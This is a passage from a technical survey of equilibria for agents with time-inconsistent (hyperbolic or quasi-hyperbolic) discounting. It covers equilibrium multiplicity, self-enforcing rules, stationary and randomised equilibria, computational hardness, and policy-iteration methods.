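- It would collect again at step k + H. Otherwise age k + 1 would have no collecting step ahead in its window and would have to collect, which contradicts the previous point.
- The first collecting step is at most H. If it were a later step m, age m − H would have no collecting step ahead in its window, so it would have to collect before m.

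The collecting steps must therefore be m, m + H, m + 2H and so on, for some m from 1 to H. Each of these sets meets the condition, so there are exactly H equilibria. With H = 1, the agent collects at every step. With H = 2, it collects either on odd steps or on even steps, and these are the two equilibria that Lattimore and Hutter identify.

The agent collects at step m, the first step in the set. With a horizon of 10, its reward is therefore between 1/2 and 10/11, depending on the equilibrium.

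### Choosing among equilibria

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first age could choose the policy, since it moves first. With a horizon of 2, age 1 prefers to collect on even steps, because it then gets 2/3 instead of 1/2. With a horizon of H, it prefers to wait until step H to collect for the first time. This is also its best plan overall, so the agent loses nothing when measured by age 1's weights.

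But age 2 can reason in the same way. Once the agent has waited, it can collect 2/3 at step 2 as agreed, or switch to the odd-step equilibrium and receive 3/4 at step 3. If every age can choose the equilibrium again, the agent waits forever, just like a naive one. Subgame perfection doesn't prevent this, because it rules out gains from a change by one age alone but not from a change that all the remaining ages make together.

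Ties can also produce several equilibria, even when every episode has a limited length, as Skalse and Abate prove for hyperbolic discounting. Suppose exercising in their gym example brings a reward of −15 instead of −16. At the second step, exercising is then worth −15 + 15 = 0, the same as going home. If the agent would exercise, buying the membership is worth −1 − 7.5 + 10 = 1.5, so it buys. If it would go home, buying is worth −1, so it doesn't buy. Both policies are equilibria, with values of 1.5 and 0 at the first step.

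Averaging the two policies doesn't give a third equilibrium. The averaged agent would buy half the time and, having bought, exercise half the time. Buying would then be worth 0.25, so the agent should always buy. Skalse and Abate select a "canonical" policy, which gives equal probability to all tied actions, and prove that every episodic environment has exactly one. In this example, this policy always buys and then exercises half the time.

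That choice suits their purpose of predicting one behaviour for each set of rewards, but it is less attractive as a way for an agent to act. Always exercising would not lower the agent's value at age 2 and would raise its value at age 1 from 0.25 to 1.5. Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2022), in *Time-consistent equilibria in dynamic models with recursive payoffs and behavioral discounting*, break ties in favour of the agent's earlier preferences. In their models of saving with a bias towards the present, an agent that is indifferent between two amounts invests the larger one, which it preferred at earlier ages.

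### Rules that enforce themselves

When several histories can lead to the same choice, the agent can base its action on what it did earlier. Balbus and colleagues call policies that use only the recent past "short memory" and those that depend on more of the past "long memory". They cite a 2015 study by Douglas Bernheim and colleagues for long-memory policies. Under such a policy, the agent can respond at later ages to a lapse, which gives it a reason not to lapse at its current age.

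Suppose the agent faces the same choice every two steps. It can take 0.5 immediately, or wait and receive 1 at the next step. The next round then begins either way. The agent discounts quasi-hyperbolically with b = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. When the choice arrives, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the agent prefers to take 0.5 immediately. But when it plans for later rounds, b applies to both options, so it compares 0.5 with 0.9 and prefers to wait in those rounds.

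If the policy depends only on the state and the time step, the current choice has no effect on later ones. The agent then compares 0.5 with 0.45 in every round, so the only equilibrium of this kind always takes 0.5.

Now consider the rule "wait if you have waited in every earlier round, and otherwise take 0.5". The weights on all later rounds add up to 0.5 × (0.81 + 0.81² + …), or about 2.13. Those rounds are therefore worth 1.92 if the agent waits in all of them and 1.07 if it never does. Its options are:

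| History | Value of waiting | Value of taking 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No lapse so far | 0.45 + 1.92 = 2.37 | 0.50 + 1.07 = 1.57 |
| At least one lapse | 0.45 + 1.07 = 1.52 | 0.50 + 1.07 = 1.57 |

After either kind of history, the agent's best action is the one the rule requires, so the rule is an equilibrium. The agent waits in every round without a fine, deposit or other outside device. No policy based on the state alone can express this rule, because every round starts in the same state.

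The existence proof can't produce this equilibrium, which works only because there is no last round. If all rewards stop after some round, the agent has no later rewards to protect in that round and takes 0.5. In the round before, its choice can't affect the last one, so it takes 0.5 there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The agent therefore takes 0.5 in every round in all equilibria of the shortened environments, and also in their limit.

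The same kind of rule is a counterexample to Lattimore and Hutter's claim that the equilibrium is unique if no two policies have the same value at any age. Without ties, backward induction gives a single answer in a finite life, but an infinite life can still have several equilibria. Suppose b and δ are both 1/2 and the early reward is 0.27. No two sequences of choices then have the same value when the agent chooses, but keeping the rule is worth 0.333 and breaking it is worth 0.315, so both the rule and the policy of always taking the early reward are equilibria.

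### Lapses and forgiveness

With the original numbers, the rule leaves the agent with a value of 1.57 after a lapse, but forgetting the lapse and restarting the rule would give it 2.37. An agent that expected to restart would lapse, because taking 0.5 now and waiting in all later rounds is worth 2.42. It would reason the same way in every round, so it would keep lapsing and the rule would fail.

Lattimore and Hutter call the problem of choosing an equilibrium surprisingly understudied, but the economist Narayana Kocherlakota had proposed an answer in 1996, which he called reconsideration-proofness. It applies to problems in which the agent faces the same situation at every age. The equilibrium must give the agent the same value after every history, so that the agent would not gain at any age by acting as if the past had been different. It must also have the highest value of all equilibria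 that do this.

The strict rule fails this test because its value drops from 2.37 to 1.57 after a lapse. Always taking 0.5 gives the same value after every history, but a milder rule gives a higher value. Under the milder rule, the agent must take 0.5 in the round after a lapse as a penalty. A random signal from the environment then ends the penalty with probability 61/81 (about 0.75) and otherwise extends it for another round.

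In a penalty round, the agent receives 0.5 immediately but risks a longer penalty. With this probability the two effects balance, and its value is 2.37, the same as when it has kept the rule. It therefore gains nothing by ignoring a lapse or by acting as if one had happened. Lapsing is worth only 2.22, so the agent keeps waiting.

No equilibrium that gives the same value v after every history can do better. Rewards from the next round onwards are worth at most 0.81v to the current age. An age that waits therefore has v ≤ 0.45 + 0.81v, so v is at most 2.37. If no age ever waits, v is 1.57.

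### Equilibria that depend only on the state

Most planning programs search for a stationary policy, in which the action depends only on the current state. Sometimes no deterministic stationary policy is an equilibrium. For example, suppose an agent with a job to do receives 0.5 at each step it delays the job, 0 at the step when it does the job, and 0.7 at every step afterwards. Its discount is quasi-hyperbolic, again with b = 0.5 and δ = 0.9.

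Compared with never doing the job, doing it now adds −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 9 = 0.4 to the agent's value, and doing it at the next step adds 0.585. If the agent would always do the job at later ages, it waits for the next step. If it would never do the job later, it does it now. So neither "always do it" nor "never do it" is an equilibrium.

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem still holds, because their policies can depend on the history and therefore on the time. In one equilibrium, the agent does the job at steps 1, 6, 11 and so on, if it is still undone. This is an equilibrium because the agent would rather wait up to four steps than do the job now, but would rather do it now than wait five.

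A stationary equilibrium also exists if the agent can randomise. If it does the job with probability 8/45, or about 0.18, at each step, then leaving the job for later is worth 0.4, the same as doing it now. The agent is indifferent, so it has no reason to change the probability.

Anna Jaśkiewicz and Andrzej Nowak proved in 2021 that randomised stationary equilibria exist under quasi-hyperbolic discounting. According to Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes*, they allow very general state spaces but require bounded, continuous rewards and transition probabilities with continuous densities. Their proof also relies on the form of the discount. Because the weights are geometric from the next step onwards, a single function U(s), the geometric value of following the policy from state s, is enough to describe the future. The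 agent chooses the action with the highest value of

r + bδ·E[U(s′)]

where r is the current reward and s′ is the next state.

Bayraktar and colleagues extend the existence result to general discount functions, for environments with finitely many states. They assume that the discounted rewards have a finite total, and that rewards and transition probabilities don't change abruptly as the action varies over a continuous range. They first add a small bonus for randomness, λ times the entropy of the agent's choice. The best response then gives each action a probability density proportional to e^(value/λ), and it changes smoothly with the policy at later ages. A fixed-point theorem therefore gives a policy that is the best response to itself. As λ goes to zero, a subsequence of these policies converges to an equilibrium of the original problem, which has no bonus. Under geometric discounting,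 the agent doesn't need to randomise, because a deterministic policy can always match the best value.

Deterministic stationary equilibria exist in some models of saving. Balbus and colleagues prove this for quasi-hyperbolic discounting, even when this year's investment fully determines next year's wealth. For more general discount functions, they require next year's wealth to be random, with no single level having positive probability. They note that counterexamples exist without that randomness.

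### The cost of finding an equilibrium

An existence proof based on compactness doesn't show how to compute the policy. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* gives a constructive method for agents whose geometric discount factor, g(t), changes with age t. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that g(t) converges as t grows.

The construction relies on the discount factors at which the agent's optimal policy changes. For example, if the agent can take a reward of 0.5 now or 1 at the next step, it prefers the early reward when its discount factor is below 0.5 and the late one when it is above. The paper calls a factor degenerate if two non-equivalent policies are both optimal under it. Only finitely many factors are degenerate, because the difference between two policies' values is a ratio of polynomials in the factor, which has finitely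 many zeros unless it is zero everywhere.

If g(t) converges to a non-degenerate factor, then from some step T onwards it stays within an interval that contains no degenerate factors, so the same stationary policies are optimal at every age from T. The method picks one of these policies for all ages from T and works backwards to find the actions at earlier ages, which gives an equilibrium that is constant from T. The number of calculations grows with T², because the agent at each earlier age must evaluate the choices at later ages with that earlier age's factor.

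The assumption about the limit matters. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 0.5 now and a reward of 1 at the next step, and its discount factor approaches 0.5 while alternating above and below it. If the agent considers only the state and the time, it switches between the two options forever.

The paper shows that even deciding whether some equilibrium starts with a given action is EXPTIME-hard. This problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time in all cases. The result holds even when the discount factor is a positive constant until step T and 0 afterwards.

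The proof starts from the problem of finding the first action in a Markov decision process with a deadline, which other researchers had shown to be equally hard. It adds an exit to every state, with a large reward followed by a larger penalty. At the first age with a factor of 0, the agent ignores the penalty and takes the exit. At earlier ages it avoids the exit, so it faces the original problem with a deadline.

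The hardness therefore comes from the length of the deadline and doesn't require a conflict between ages. The input gives T in binary, so a deadline of a million steps takes only 20 digits, and each further digit doubles the number of steps a program may have to work through. The hardness disappears if the size of the input grows in proportion to T.

An approximate equilibrium, in which no age can gain more than ε by changing its action, exists whenever the factor converges, even to a degenerate value. To compute one, the paper's main algorithm requires the limit to be below 1 − c for a known positive c. It also needs a procedure that finds a step T after which the factor stays within a chosen tolerance of g(T). It then treats the factor as constant from T onwards and works backwards as before. The running time is at most

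α + poly(|A|, |S|)·β²

where α is the time needed to find T, β is an upper limit on T, and the polynomial depends on the numbers of actions and states.

The speed of convergence greatly affects how many steps the factor takes to come within the algorithm's tolerance of its limit. Suppose there are 10 states, rewards are at most 1, ε is 0.01 and c is 0.05. The tolerance is then about 1.6 × 10^(−9). The factors 0.9 − 0.4/2^t and 0.9 − 0.4/(t + 1) both start at 0.5 and approach 0.9, but the first comes within this tolerance by step 28, while the second takes about 256 million steps.

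### Algorithms that look for equilibria

Bayraktar and colleagues criticise reinforcement learning researchers for computing policies that are optimal only from the agent's first age. They consider such policies unsustainable, but this objection doesn't apply to programs that keep their original weights.

For agents whose weights do change, recent work adapts policy iteration, a standard planning method that repeatedly evaluates the current policy and replaces each action with the best response. Under geometric discounting, each round improves the policy or leaves its value unchanged. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026), which studies the method in continuous time, explains why this guarantee fails when preferences are inconsistent. The aim is then to reach an equilibrium rather than to increase a single value, and the equilibrium's value is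 not known in advance.

*Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) gives an example of how the method can go wrong. The agent is in a state with a penalty of 2 per step, and leaving for good carries a penalty of 6. It can also leave with any probability p between 0 and 1, for a penalty of 6p. The agent weights a penalty k steps away by the average of 0.99^k and 0.01^k, which is about 0.5 at the next step and then falls slowly.

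If the agent would leave at later ages, staying one more step brings a penalty of about 2 + 3 = 5, less than the 6 for leaving now, so the best response is to stay. If it would almost always stay at later ages, the penalty for staying is about 2 + 51 = 53, so the best response is to leave. The program changes the actions at all ages at once, so it alternates between leaving and staying and never converges. In the equilibrium, the agent leaves with a probability of about 0.48 at each step.

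With sufficiently steep discounting, Cao and Wang prove that the method converges. They use the same entropy bonus as Bayraktar and colleagues, and the distance to the equilibrium with the bonus shrinks by at least a fixed factor θ < 1 in each round. In a finite environment, no age can gain more than

C·(λ(1 + |ln λ|) + θ^(n−1)·E)

by departing from the policy of round n, where E is the initial error and C is a constant. The first term is the error caused by the bonus, and the second is the error that remains after n rounds.

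More rounds reduce only the second term. Reducing the first term requires a smaller λ, but θ is proportional to 1/λ, so a smaller bonus slows convergence and eventually pushes θ above 1. For a given discount, the guaranteed bound on the total error therefore can't be reduced to zero.

Cao and Wang also tested the method in an environment with six states, using the average of 0.85^k and 0.1^k as the discount. The difference between successive rounds shrank at a roughly constant exponential rate, which supports convergence. But they set λ to 2.5, and their error bound covers only λ up to 1, so the test doesn't show how close the result is to an equilibrium without the bonus.

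Their program must be given the environment's transition probabilities and rewards. Methods for learning an equilibrium by trial and error are less developed. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress in continuous time as very limited. It points to conceptual and technical difficulties with randomised policies and uses deterministic ones instead.

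The policies in Cao and Wang's method depend on the state and the time, but not on whether the agent kept a rule at earlier ages. In the repeated choice between 0.5 now and 1 at the next step, a program limited to such policies could find only the equilibrium that always takes 0.5. The state would have to include a record of past lapses for the program to find an equilibrium that waits.
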